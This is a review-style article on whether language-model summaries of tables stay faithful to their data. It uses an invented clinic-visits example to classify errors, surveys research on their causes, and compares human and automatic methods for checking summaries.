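# Faithfulness of generated summaries to source data, and whether checkable intermediate computation improves it

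## What does it mean for a summary to be faithful to its data?

Data-to-text generation produces prose from structured data, such as tables, database records or query results. Researchers have built systems that write weather forecasts, restaurant descriptions and basketball game reports this way. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, describe the traditional design as a pipeline with separate stages for choosing the content, planning the sentences and wording them. A large language model does all of this at once, from a prompt that contains the table. Its prose is usually fluent, but some of the figures may not follow from the table.

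A generated text is faithful if every claim in it either appears in the source data or follows from them. *Automatic Logical Forms improve fidelity in Table-to-Text generation* (2023) includes correctness in its definition of the task, so a smooth paragraph with a wrong total is unfaithful and fails the task. One proposed remedy for unfaithful text is to make the system show its calculations in a form that a person or a program can check. Whether that helps depends on what counts as an error and what counts as a checkable calculation.

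### A table and a faulty summary

This invented table gives the number of visits to clinics in three regions.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 460 |
| South | 250 | 240 |
| East | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 900 |

A language model might produce the following summary of it:

> Visits rose 11% to 900. North grew fastest, up 60%. South slipped 4%. East added 50 visits after a new clinic opened.

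A claim is the smallest statement in a summary that a reader can judge true or false on its own. These four sentences contain seven claims, if the direction and size of a change count as one claim.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What the table yields | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits reached 900 | Copied figure | 2025 total: 900 | Supported |
| Visits rose 11% | Derived figure | (900 − 800) / 800 = 12.5% | Contradicted |
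| North grew fastest | Comparison | North 15%, South −4%, East 33.3% | Contradicted |
| North rose 60% | Derived figure | (460 − 400) / 400 = 15% | Contradicted |
| South fell 4% | Derived figure | (240 − 250) / 250 = −4% | Supported |
| East added 50 visits | Derived figure | 200 − 150 = 50 | Supported |
| A new clinic opened in East | Interpretation | Nothing | Not checkable |

A single verdict on the whole text would hide most of this. *SCOPE* (2025), which presents a training method for reducing unfaithful output, has people compare two descriptions of the same table. Its instructions count a description as unfaithful if it contains even one unsupported detail, and count two unfaithful descriptions as a tie. Under that rule, a version of the clinic summary with three of its four bad claims corrected would only tie with the original.

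The same instructions require the table to support every detail "directly". It is unclear whether South's 4% fall meets that requirement, since no cell contains the number. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, which deals with news articles, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) use a more generous rule and count anything a reader can infer from the source as supported. Tables need this rule even more than articles do, because without it a faithful summary could only repeat cells.

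### Agreement with the data and agreement with the world

Factuality is agreement with the world, and a claim can be faithful without being factual, or the reverse. If a clerk mistyped North's figure for 2025 and the true number of visits was 480, a summary that gives the table's figure of 460 is faithful but false. If a new clinic really did open in East, the last claim in the summary is true but unfaithful, because the table contains no information about it.

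Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is an error. Maynez and colleagues discuss a model that summarized an article about a London mayoral election and added the year, 2016. The article did not mention the year, but the model had it right, as did the journalist who wrote the original summary. They argue that such additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary. In their own study, however, human annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles and judged over 90% of the additions from outside the article to be wrong. Those were one-sentence summaries by 2020 systems, so the percentage can't be applied to current models. Still, a reader who has only the source cannot tell a true addition from a false one.

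Hallucination is the common term for generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the field of data-to-text generation has very little tolerance for it. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 evaluations in which people judged hallucinations, across summarization, data-to-text generation and other tasks. Most evaluations compared the output with the source it was meant to convey. Only seven papers compared it with outside knowledge, and for another eleven the reviewers could not tell what the output was compared with.

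A claim can be unfaithful to its data because the data contradict it, which the literature calls an intrinsic hallucination, or because the data do not show whether it is true, which is called an extrinsic hallucination. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a basketball table in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. A sentence that gives their record as 18–4 contradicts the table. A sentence that says they won six of their last seven games may well be true, but it cannot be checked against a table with only season totals and one game's score. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a more recent survey, uses the same distinction.

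Papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently, though. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it misuses material from the source, whether or not the source rules it out. In one of their examples, a summary calls the candidate Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. The article mentions both Khan and the office but does not confirm that he held it. Ji and colleagues call a claim extrinsic if the article neither supports nor contradicts it. The words "contradicted" and "not checkable" avoid this ambiguity. They also match what an editor has to do next, which is to correct North's 60% from the table and either find another source for the new clinic or remove it.

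### Four kinds of claim and what would verify them

To check a copied figure, a reader only has to look it up in the source data, as long as they check the row and column as well as the number. For example, the value 240 appears in the clinic table, but the statement "East had 240 visits" is false.

A derived figure is a number calculated from the data but not found in it. To verify one, a checker needs the right inputs and the right formula, and searching for the number itself can mislead. *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a medal table in which Colombia has one gold medal, three silver and no bronze. Checkers of the time turned each sentence into a subject, an attribute and a value, and then looked for a match. Such a checker rejects the correct sentence "Colombia has 4 medals in total" because no cell holds a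 total of 4. It would also reject East's 50 additional visits.

Comparisons often contain no numbers, but they can depend on more of the table than any single figure does. Checking "North grew fastest" requires a growth rate for every region. Confirming the correct version, "East grew fastest", also requires some assurance that no region is missing. The clinic table provides it, because the three regions add up to the total in both years. "North grew fastest" would be true if it referred to visits gained, since North gained the most, 60 against East's 50. But the summary pairs the claim with a percentage, so the natural reading is that it refers to the rate of growth, and the claim is false because East's rate was higher.

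Everyday quantity words need the same care. Eida and colleagues use the standard definition of "most" from formal semantics, in which "most R are S" is true when more than half the members of set R also belong to set S, or |R ∩ S| > ½|R|. "Most regions grew" is therefore true of the clinic table, where two of the three regions grew.

A comparison can also be wrong even when it refers only to things in the table. Eida and colleagues separate grounding, which requires a statement to refer only to things in the table, from accuracy, which requires the stated relation to hold. They asked four openly available models for statements about small synthetic tables. Every statement from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was grounded, but only 49% passed their automatic accuracy check. Human annotators were more lenient, accepting 56% on a sample of the tables. The statement "North grew fastest, up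 60%" has the same fault. Its region and measure come from the table, but both of its claims are false.

Interpretations add a judgment or an explanation. A judgment becomes checkable once someone fixes a threshold for it. *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020), which describes a tool for checking energy reports, discusses the statement that the solar market "expanded aggressively". A query can establish that the market expanded, but checking "aggressively" requires a threshold, and a sensible one for energy may be wrong for finance or cars. In another example, oil demand "scarcely grows". The tool calculates an annual increase of 0.012 million barrels a day, but a person still has to decide whether "scarcely" fits.

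No threshold can make the table support the claim about the new clinic, because the table does not cover that event. Such explanations are common when people write about data. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, sorted 2,147 sentences describing charts, most of them written by paid participants in an online survey. About 35% gave statistics or comparisons that software could compute from the underlying data. Another 43% described broader patterns, where wording depends partly on what the viewer notices, and 13% added context or causes from outside the chart. Participants were told to go beyond the chart's basic elements, so these shares may not apply to clinic reports. Even so, a checker that handles only calculations would have been little help with many of these sentences.

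### The executable-path condition

For figures, the standard can be exact. Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiNarrate*, state it as a condition on every numerical claim: there should exist an executable computation path, meaning a series of operations that a computer can run on the data, which reproduces the stated value. If D is the source data and v is the value in the text, there must be a program π such that π(D) = v. For the growth in total visits, π could be a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, over the three regional rows:

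`SELECT 100.0 * (SUM(visits_2025) - SUM(visits_2024)) / SUM(visits_2024) FROM regions`

The query returns 12.5, so "visits rose 12.5%" meets the condition.

In practice "reproduces" has to allow for rounding, and the choice of rule can change whether a figure counts as correct. Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, accept a figure if the query result rounds to it at any number of significant digits. Karagiannis and colleagues instead accept a figure if its relative difference from the result is below a limit set by the user. For example, a true growth rate of 12.5% rounds to 10% at one significant digit, so the rounding rule accepts "10%" and rejects "11%". A relative tolerance of 15% accepts "11%" and rejects "10%", because 11 is within 15% of 12.5 and 10 is not. A summary's error count therefore depends a little on the checker's settings,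 although North's 60% would be an error under any sensible setting.

Taken literally, the condition is also too easy to meet. With enough cells and operations, some program will reproduce almost any number. The faulty 11% has an executable path, because dividing the 100 extra visits by 900, the later total, gives 11.1%. Even 60% has one, since South's 240 visits in 2025 are 60% of North's 400 in 2024. For a summary to be faithful, the path has to be the calculation that the sentence describes.

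Jo and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of a claim, which consists of a specific query and a stated result. Their example is a newspaper article that mentions four lifetime bans in a database of American football suspensions. The matching query counts the rows where the suspension is indefinite, and the claim is correct if that query returns four. If a different query happened to return four, that would not show that the claim is correct. The matching query depends on what the sentence means, and Jo and colleagues consider choosing it the hardest step in checking.

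The condition also covers comparisons if the program returns true or false instead of a number. A program for "North grew fastest" would calculate three growth rates, test whether North's is the largest, and return false. There is no program to write for the statement about the new clinic.

### Programs that ran and steps that a model only wrote

A verifiable intermediate computation is a recorded step between the data and the text, such as a query, a program or a formula, that someone else can rerun or check. The SQL query above is one. A reasoning trace is a set of calculation steps that a model writes out as text and that no program has executed. The two can look alike, but a trace can contain a false equation such as "(900 − 800) / 800 = 11%", while a computer that evaluates the left-hand side will always return 0.125, or 12.5%. A reader can check a trace by redoing its arithmetic.

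In Eida and colleagues' study, each model wrote a short Python function to test each of its own statements, for instance that everyone in a table had a systolic blood pressure between 112 and 156. The prompt for this step included the column names and the statements but not the values in the cells. The model therefore could not work out the answer and write it into the code, so the verdict had to come from running the function on the table.

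Executing a program guarantees only that the result follows from the program and the data. A program that divides the increase in visits by the wrong denominator, 900, still runs without an error and returns 11.1%. A reader who sees only "11%" has to reconstruct the calculation to find the mistake. Including the program with the summary makes the wrong denominator easier to spot, but doesn't correct the figure in the text.

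Fewer errors in the text are a separate benefit, which could come from having a computer do the arithmetic even if no reader ever saw the program. Fuller coverage of the data is another. A summary that consisted only of "South slipped 4%", backed by a flawless query, would have perfect precision (the share of its claims that the data support) but would omit that total visits grew by an eighth.

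## Why do generated summaries state wrong figures?

A wrong figure can come from the model's training texts, from how the table is presented to the model, or from a mistake in calculating or writing. The finished sentence rarely shows which of these caused the error. If a summary of the clinic table gave South 460 visits, the model might have read the wrong row, or read the right row and written the wrong name. Researchers separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the table's layout or the training texts, and checking whether the errors change.

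### Training texts that go beyond their data

Before general-purpose language models, developers usually trained data-to-text systems on tables paired with human-written reference texts. When the reference texts contain facts that the tables lack, a model can learn to add such facts itself. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) includes an example of a reference text that calls a restaurant reasonably priced, although the data include no price.

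Collecting pairs of tables and text automatically makes such mismatches more likely. *Learning to Reason for Text Generation from Scientific Tables* (Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues, 2021) paired tables from computer science papers with passages from the same papers. Experts selected some of the passages, choosing only those that someone could have written from the table and its caption. A program selected others by taking paragraphs that mentioned the table, and these often explained why one system had beaten another, which a writer could not have learned from the table.

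It is less clear how much harm imperfect training texts do. Moosavi and colleagues trained two models, BART and T5, on 200 expert-selected pairs, and only about 10% of the statements in the output were correct. Adding about 13,000 automatically collected pairs raised that to about 40%, but adding another 26,000 pairs from a different field lowered it to 20% for BART and 30% for T5. So the imperfect texts helped at first, presumably because 200 examples are too few to learn the task.

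Mahapatra and Garain looked for a more direct link. They measured the divergence between data *s* and reference text *r* by the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, LCS(*s*, *r*):

div(*s*, *r*) = 1 − LCS(*s*, *r*) / max(|*s*|, |*r*|)

Here |*s*| and |*r*| are the lengths in words. They fine-tuned several models, which means training them further for one task, and sorted the test examples by divergence. Consistency scores fell as divergence rose in all six models they analyzed this way. The result is weaker than it looks because they sorted the test examples, not the training examples, and their automatic scores generally compared the output with the reference text. A faithful sentence can therefore lose points if the reference text omits something in the data.

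This cause has probably weakened, because today's general-purpose models can describe a table from an instruction alone, without training on such pairs. It can return when a company fine-tunes a model on its own reports.

### Tables that lose their structure

A language model usually receives a table as one long string of text. If the clinic table is written out row by row, it becomes "Region 2024 2025, North 400 460, South 250 240" and so on. North stays beside its values, but the model has to match the position of 460 to a header further back to link it to 2025. If the table is written out column by column, as in "2025: 460 240 200", the year stays close to its values, but the model has to work out the region from each value's position.

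Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, gave three small open models the same synthetic 256-cell tables written out row by row and column by column, and asked for the value in a named column of a particular row. On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, the models were 42 to 54 percentage points more accurate with the row-by-row form. On tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, they were 35 to 59 points more accurate with the column-by-column form.

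Most wrong answers were real values from the wrong cell. When one model read the wide tables row by row, its answer came from the right row 69% of the time but from the right column only 4% of the time. In a summary, that mistake would produce a real figure for the wrong year. These models have only three or four billion parameters, and a larger one would probably read the three regions of the clinic table correctly.

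Complicated headers make the problem worse. *LTEM* (2026), which compares six ways of writing out tables, says that merged cells and headers on several levels make tables harder to read. *Orthogonal Hierarchical Decomposition for Structure-Aware Table Understanding with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that flattening a table separates a value from the higher headings that give it meaning. Suppose a merged heading above both years in the clinic table read "Visits (thousands)". If only the years stayed beside the values, a summary could report 460 visits instead of 460,000. Repeating the labels helps. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports that models connect values to headers more easily in JSON, a data format that repeats the column name in every row.

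Some wrong figures come from problems in the input that exist before the table is flattened into text. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024) studied political tables from ToTTo, a dataset that pairs selected cells of Wikipedia tables with short descriptions. In one election table, Eleanor Holmes Norton has 90% of the vote and Sprague Simonds has 7.54%. The selected cells included both names but only Simonds's percentage. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, wrote that Norton won with 7.54% and that Simonds received 22.38%. After the researchers added the missing cells, the model gave both percentages correctly. Other inputs packed several candidates, parties and percentages into one cell, or had a column headed only "±".

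The researchers repaired such inputs by hand and counted the factual errors in the new output.

| Model | Inputs repaired | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 210 | 134 | 51 | 62% |
| T5-large | 210 | 95 | 41 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 50 | 24 | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 45 | 11 | 76% |

These reductions may overstate how often bad input causes errors. Sundararajan and colleagues started from examples that had already produced errors, so almost any change to the input might have removed some of them, and they did not test harmless changes for comparison. Omissions also became more common, with the number of error-free but incomplete texts from Llama 2 13B rising from four to eight out of 40. In cases like Norton's, however, the cause is hard to doubt, because the model filled exactly the gap the input had left.

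### Evidence lost in long inputs

A model can misread a table even when the table fits in its context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. *RUST-BENCH* (2025) reports tests of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on tables of 10,000 to 85,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy fell steadily as the tables grew, and the drop was steepest beyond 35,000 to 50,000 tokens, even though such models typically accept 128,000 or more.

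*Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026) describes a similar limit for GPT-5. Given a whole table in a single prompt, the model failed at simple tasks, such as picking out the players born after the fall of the Berlin Wall, when the table reached somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 rows. The prompt was still far below the model's limit of 400,000 tokens.

Lost rows can make a summary wrong as well as incomplete. If a model adds up the visits to 3,000 clinics but skips 40 clinics, its total will be too low even if it adds the rest correctly.

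The position of a fact in the input can also affect whether a summary includes it. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) tested how models summarize the section of American companies' annual reports in which managers discuss the results. Among the sentences that GPT-4 took almost word for word from a report, more than 60% came from the first fifth. After the researchers shuffled the paragraphs, GPT-4 still favored whatever came first. Claude 2 drew evenly on the shuffled text, so its earlier preference for the opening probably reflected the overview that these reports begin with. The summaries also included few numbers from tables. More than half of the numbers in the reports appeared only in tables, but these made up about 8% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries and 5% in GPT-4's. Such omissions make a summary less complete, but they don't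 make any of its statements false.

Current systems can avoid putting a huge table into the prompt. *OpenTableRAG* (2026) presents a system that searches a company's database and works on what it finds. With either GPT-6.1 Terra or Qwen3.8-27B, it correctly answered over 60% of questions in the half of the test with larger tables (more than about 151,000 rows). Failing to find the right table caused more errors than reasoning over the table or combining the results, so the system still misses evidence, but mostly before the model has read any of it.

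### Real numbers in the wrong place

Cao and colleagues also checked the figures in the summaries. For a random sample of 20 reports, the lead author traced the numbers in each summary by Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 back to the source. The team sorted the errors into four categories, and the table shows each as a share of all the numbers checked.

| Category | Meaning | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
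|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | No source in the report | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Arithmetic error | Wrong calculation from real numbers | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | Number rounded wrongly | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | Real number attached to the wrong thing | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| Stated total | | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

Context mismatch was the most common error for all three models. For example, a summary might report a $75 million profit as a $75 million debt.

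These percentages describe models that are several generations old, and they are based on very few errors. For Claude 2.1, they work out to four context mismatches, three rounding errors, two fabricated numbers and one arithmetic error among about 250 numbers. The categories also add up to less than the stated totals for Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. One published example of a context mismatch looks faithful, because the summary states that subscriptions were 89% of revenue in 2018, and the report gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017.

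GPT-4 made no arithmetic errors partly because it calculated little. Its summaries contained an average of 0.46 numbers that were not in the report, compared with 2.76 for Claude 2.1. Annotation showed that such numbers often came from rounding or simple calculations. A model can still misstate a figure it copies by attaching it to the wrong thing.

The clinic summary's figure of 60% for North has the wrong unit. North gained 60 visits, correctly calculated as 460 − 400, but the summary presents that count as a percentage. The same confusion may explain the summary's claim that North grew fastest, because 60 is the largest gain in the table.

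Newer models still pick the wrong data at times. In *Trustworthy Language from Structured Evidence*, Trigg (2026) gave models a table and an exact series of operations, such as selecting certain rows and averaging a column, and asked for the result of each step. Five larger models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged 90.4% across 700 tasks. They scored lowest on sums and averages, at 85.4%, partly because they miscalculated. But most failures across the different operations came from selecting the wrong rows or from matching names too strictly or too loosely.

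Trigg's scores are less reliable than this list of failures. A task counted as correct only if the model's steps matched the reference steps completely. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 96.9% against 80.7% for GPT-5.1. That ranking probably reflects the format of the answers more than the models' ability.

### Arithmetic without a tool

Without a program to run, a model produces the answer to a sum like any other text, one token at a time. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer. Every model that worked without a tool became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits.

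Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the addition errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% by GPT-5 and 92% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, the model shifted the digits of one number to the left or right before adding. In the other, it carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. The shifts seem to depend partly on how the model receives a number. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

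Few summaries contain 20-digit numbers, but models also make mistakes when multiplying much shorter ones. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on almost 17,000 multiplications of numbers with one to four digits. Without tools, the models got between 25% and 61% right. Wrong answers from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average, so a reader would seldom catch them by checking whether they looked plausible. Models can also make mistakes when adding long columns of numbers. In an example from *ASTRA* (2026), a model that added up figures in its text got 48,154 instead of 51,596.

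This cause has probably weakened more than the others. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use a tool for larger calculations. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the general decline when it could run code. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Neither team tested division, which a percentage change requires, but the numbers in the clinic table are short and a program would divide them correctly.

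The 11% in the clinic summary uses the 2025 total as its base instead of the 2024 total. The division is correct, so the error doesn't look like a slip in arithmetic.

### Remembered figures and added explanations

A model can also write a figure it learned in training that has nothing to do with the input. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 examples in the style of financial reports, then had it summarize 240 financial texts. The rate at which it invented sums of money rose from 5.4% before fine-tuning to 82.5% after. Phrases such as "USD 3.3 billion" kept appearing in summaries of unrelated companies, some of them in more than a third of the output.

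The effect was clearest for texts that contained no absolute amounts. The original model invented an amount in its summaries of 0.8% of these texts, and the fine-tuned versions did so for at least 90%.

Further training on finance questions and calculation exercises made the model worse, raising its rate to 90.8% in the detailed results (the abstract gives 98%). Li and Liu conclude that the ability to calculate and the restraint to leave a number out are separate skills. Because the training mixed the two kinds of material, the calculation exercises may not have caused the increase, but they clearly didn't teach restraint. This is an extreme result from one small model, and the experiment was not designed to test whether models write less faithfully from data that conflicts with their training.

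General-purpose models add facts as well as figures from their training data. Sundararajan and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the 2014 Senate results for two American states. It instead wrote that the Republicans had gained control of the chamber with a majority of 54 to 46, which was not in the table. Even with repaired inputs and an instruction to use only the information in the table, each of the two Llama models made five additions in 40 texts. The two T5 models, which the researchers had fine-tuned on ToTTo's short descriptions, made none on the same inputs. This is probably because general-purpose models were trained on a lot of news and reference writing, in which figures usually come with background.

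The new clinic in East is an addition of this kind. The summary correctly reports East's 50 extra visits but invents the reason for them. Readers would expect an explanation for growth of a third, and a new clinic is a plausible one. A model could learn to add such explanations from paragraphs like those Moosavi and colleagues collected, in which the writers often explained a result right after stating it. However, none of these studies varied how strongly the prompt called for an explanation, so the evidence that such pressure causes errors is indirect.

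### What a calculation step could remove

A program that runs over the whole table avoids mistakes in addition and division and doesn't skip rows, as a model may. A query that selects North's 2025 visits by name also avoids having to match values to distant headers. For that reason, Ma and colleagues recommend database queries or similar tools for exact lookups. But the program needs complete data, and no query could have recovered Norton's percentage from cells that did not include it.

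A figure can also be wrong because a person or model chose the wrong calculation. *ASTRA* describes a system that tried to count the rows with an empty field but counted every row in the table, returning 46 instead of 26. Errors can enter after the calculation too, as when Gemini miscopied the result from its tool.

The faulty claims in the clinic summary show how much depends on these choices.

| Faulty claim | Likely cause | What a calculation step would do |
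|---|---|---|
| Visits rose 11% | Division by the later total | Correct it only if the program divides by the 2024 total |
| North rose 60% | A count of visits written as a percentage | Correct it if the program computes a growth rate, but not if it returns 60 visits and the model adds the percent sign |
| North grew fastest | Regions ranked by visits gained | Correct it if the program ranks growth rates |
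| A new clinic opened in East | An invented explanation | Nothing, because the table has no data on openings |

Better arithmetic has no effect on remembered figures either. Li and Liu's model produced "USD 3.3 billion" without calculating anything. A system could block such a figure by printing only numbers that have a calculation or a source cell, but that rule, not better arithmetic, would prevent the error. The rule would also allow the claim about the new clinic, which contains no number.

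## How do people check a summary against its data?

Most error counts for generated summaries depend at some point on people who check the text against its data. Researchers also test automatic checkers by comparing their results with these people's judgments, so flaws in the human checks affect both the counts and the tests. A reader can give the whole text one verdict or highlight each error. Highlighting takes longer but shows a developer or editor what to fix. Researchers call this span annotation, where a span is any run of words.

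### A protocol for marking every error

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, developed a protocol for span annotation. They tried it on 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, that three neural systems had written from game statistics. It has five steps:

1. Candidates annotate a report whose errors the researchers already know. Those who find at least 70% of the errors pass.
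2. Three annotators who passed each receive the report as a Word document, with written instructions. They look up the facts on basketball websites.
3. Each annotator highlights the wrong words, gives every error a category and writes a correction.
4. If a sentence can be corrected in several ways, the annotator chooses the one that requires the fewest changes.
5. A researcher merges the three sets of annotations and settles disagreements by majority.

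The table gives an example of each category, based on the clinic data, and the number of errors in the 21 reports.

| Category | Example | Errors | All three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "North rose 60%" | 184 | 124 |
| Name (people, places, days) | "East slipped 4%", when it was South | 105 | 75 |
| Word | "South grew 4%", when it shrank | 80 | 29 |
| Context (true but misleading) | "South slipped 4%, and East changed by 50 visits", which suggests that East shrank too | 19 | 7 |
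| Not checkable | "A new clinic opened in East" | 6 | 1 |
| Other | A nonsensical phrase | 3 | 1 |
| No majority for any category | | 21 | 0 |

That is about 20 errors per report. Thomson and Reiter suggest that a published sports report should have fewer than one error, and a medical report used for clinical decisions fewer than 0.001.

Checking a report took an annotator about 25 minutes. At $8 per annotator plus Amazon's fees, each report cost roughly $30 to check, and it also took half an hour of a researcher's time. Finding suitable people was also hard. Of the 18 workers who attempted the test, ten made no effort and four failed. Only three went on to do the main task.

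Thomson and Reiter measured agreement on the type of error with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate that chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.79, which is high, but the researchers corrected annotations that broke the instructions, which may have raised it. All three annotators agreed on about two-thirds of the number errors but on only 36% of the word errors. When they disagreed, usually one of them had not marked the error at all, which Thomson and Reiter think was generally an oversight.

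The protocol measures factuality rather than faithfulness, because annotators mark what is false in the real world, even if the system had no data about it. For example, none of the three systems had data on upcoming games, but a correct guess about a team's next opponent is not marked as an error. Thomson and Reiter believe this standard is closer to what users want. Annotators also don't have to check whether a fact they know to be true was in the system's data. The choice probably made little difference to the error count for next games, since the systems usually guessed wrong.

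### How many errors one reader misses

In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) later tested the protocol's results on a larger set of 90 reports. They took the 796 errors on which the three annotators had not matched exactly and asked four people whether each was an error. All four said yes for 88%, and three did for another 7%.

Each paid annotator working alone found between 82% and 87% of the errors on the verified list, and any two together found more than 95%. These figures are somewhat too high, because the list could not include an error that all three missed. Three of the four people who verified the errors were also the original annotators, although the researchers didn't show them their earlier answers.

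### The shared task on cheaper checks

Thomson and Reiter (2021) organized a shared task, described in *Generation Challenges*, to find cheaper substitutes for their protocol. Four teams developed methods on the same 60 annotated reports, and the organizers tested and compared the methods on 30 others. Each method had to list the position and category of every mistake.

| Method | Known errors found | Reported errors that were real |
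|---|---|---|
| Laval University, program plus one person | 84% | 88% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, automatic | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature, automatic | 52% | 49% |
| Laval University, program only | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom, automatic | 8% | 31% |

In the winning method, a program highlighted suspicious words, and a person then annotated the report, guided by the highlights. In the best automatic method, a rule-based program wrote true sentences from the game data, and a language model compared each sentence in the report with the most similar of them. Eurecom's system turned claims into queries on the game data, an approach inspired by the *Scrutinizer* tool for energy reports. The system found few errors, partly because it checked only numbers and a few simple words, but even among the numbers it missed about 80% of the errors.

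None of the automatic methods detected any context errors. Every method missed the same 84 of the 622 errors in the test reports. Of those, 26 were in comparisons, such as a claim that one team was "out-scoring" another 28–28, and 14 were in phrases like "the only other" player to reach ten points. To check such a phrase, a program has to look at every player on the team and at whom the report has already mentioned. Errors in plain numbers made up a third of all errors but only 8% of those that every method missed. These methods predate current language models, so their scores are out of date.

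### Span annotation on fresh data

Kasner and Dušek (2024) extended the method beyond basketball in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*. Language models may have seen published test sets during training, so between November 2023 and January 2024 the researchers downloaded new data on weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics and general facts. Three open seven-billion-parameter models and GPT-3.5 each wrote 500 short texts from this data.

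Without using reference texts, 100 crowdworkers compared the output with a visual display of the data and marked words as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or otherwise faulty. "Incorrect" meant that the data contradicted the text, so this study came much closer to measuring faithfulness. Saying that a phone comes in black, for example, is misleading when the data list black, blue and grey. GPT-4 marked the same texts under similar instructions at about a tenth of the cost. It listed individual errors with a reason for each, whereas many model judges give the whole text a single grade.

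| Model | Texts with an error (people / GPT-4) | Incorrect statements per text (people / GPT-4) | Not checkable per text (people / GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 86% / 94% | 1.57 / 2.79 | 1.25 / 0.91 |
| Mistral | 81% / 93% | 2.03 / 3.23 | 1.12 / 0.54 |
| Zephyr | 76% / 89% | 1.44 / 2.84 | 0.77 / 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% / 76% | 0.65 / 1.76 | 0.49 / 0.38 |

*Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, a set of slides that looks back on the study, notes that newer models do better than the old ones tested there. GPT-4 reported far more contradictions than people did, while people more often called a statement uncheckable. In the paper's count of marked words, however, people marked more words as incorrect and GPT-4 marked more as not checkable. People may have highlighted longer spans for contradictions, or the column labels may be swapped.

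Kasner and Dušek also measured how closely the annotations matched, using Pearson correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. They had a second person annotate 100 of the texts to compare people with each other.

| What they compared | Two people | People and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which words are wrong | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Number of errors in each text | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Average number of errors in each subject area | 0.85 | 0.93 |

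A small group of annotators can show fairly reliably that weather forecasts contain more errors than phone descriptions, but they can't reliably show which words in a particular forecast are wrong. People and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of all words, but only 6% of words were marked by both.

People seem to have agreed much less than in the basketball study, although the two measures aren't directly comparable, because the correlation compares marks on every word while the kappa compares types of error. The checking was also much quicker, with crowdworkers typically spending 47 minutes on 20 texts, or just over two minutes each. They had not passed a test of whether they could find errors. The texts were shorter than the basketball reports, but by less than a factor of ten.

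### Language models as annotators

*Real-World Summarization* (2025) compares two human annotators with two models, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. On a set of longer summaries, the first person marked 176 errors and the second marked 154, while Gemma 3 marked 85 and GPT-4o marked 258. The paper uses two scores, both from 0 to 1, to measure how well the marked spans overlap. On the more lenient score, the overlap was 0.34 between the two people, 0.16 between the first person and Gemma 3, and 0.19 between the first person and GPT-4o.

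On shorter summaries, the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.28, and Gemma 3's agreement with them was closer to that level, at 0.20 with one and 0.23 with the other. Gemma 3 also used the error categories in roughly the same proportions as the people, except that it marked too few statements as not checkable. GPT-4 tended to do the same in Kasner and Dušek's study. A model with this tendency might miss the claim about a new clinic in East, because nothing in the table contradicts it.

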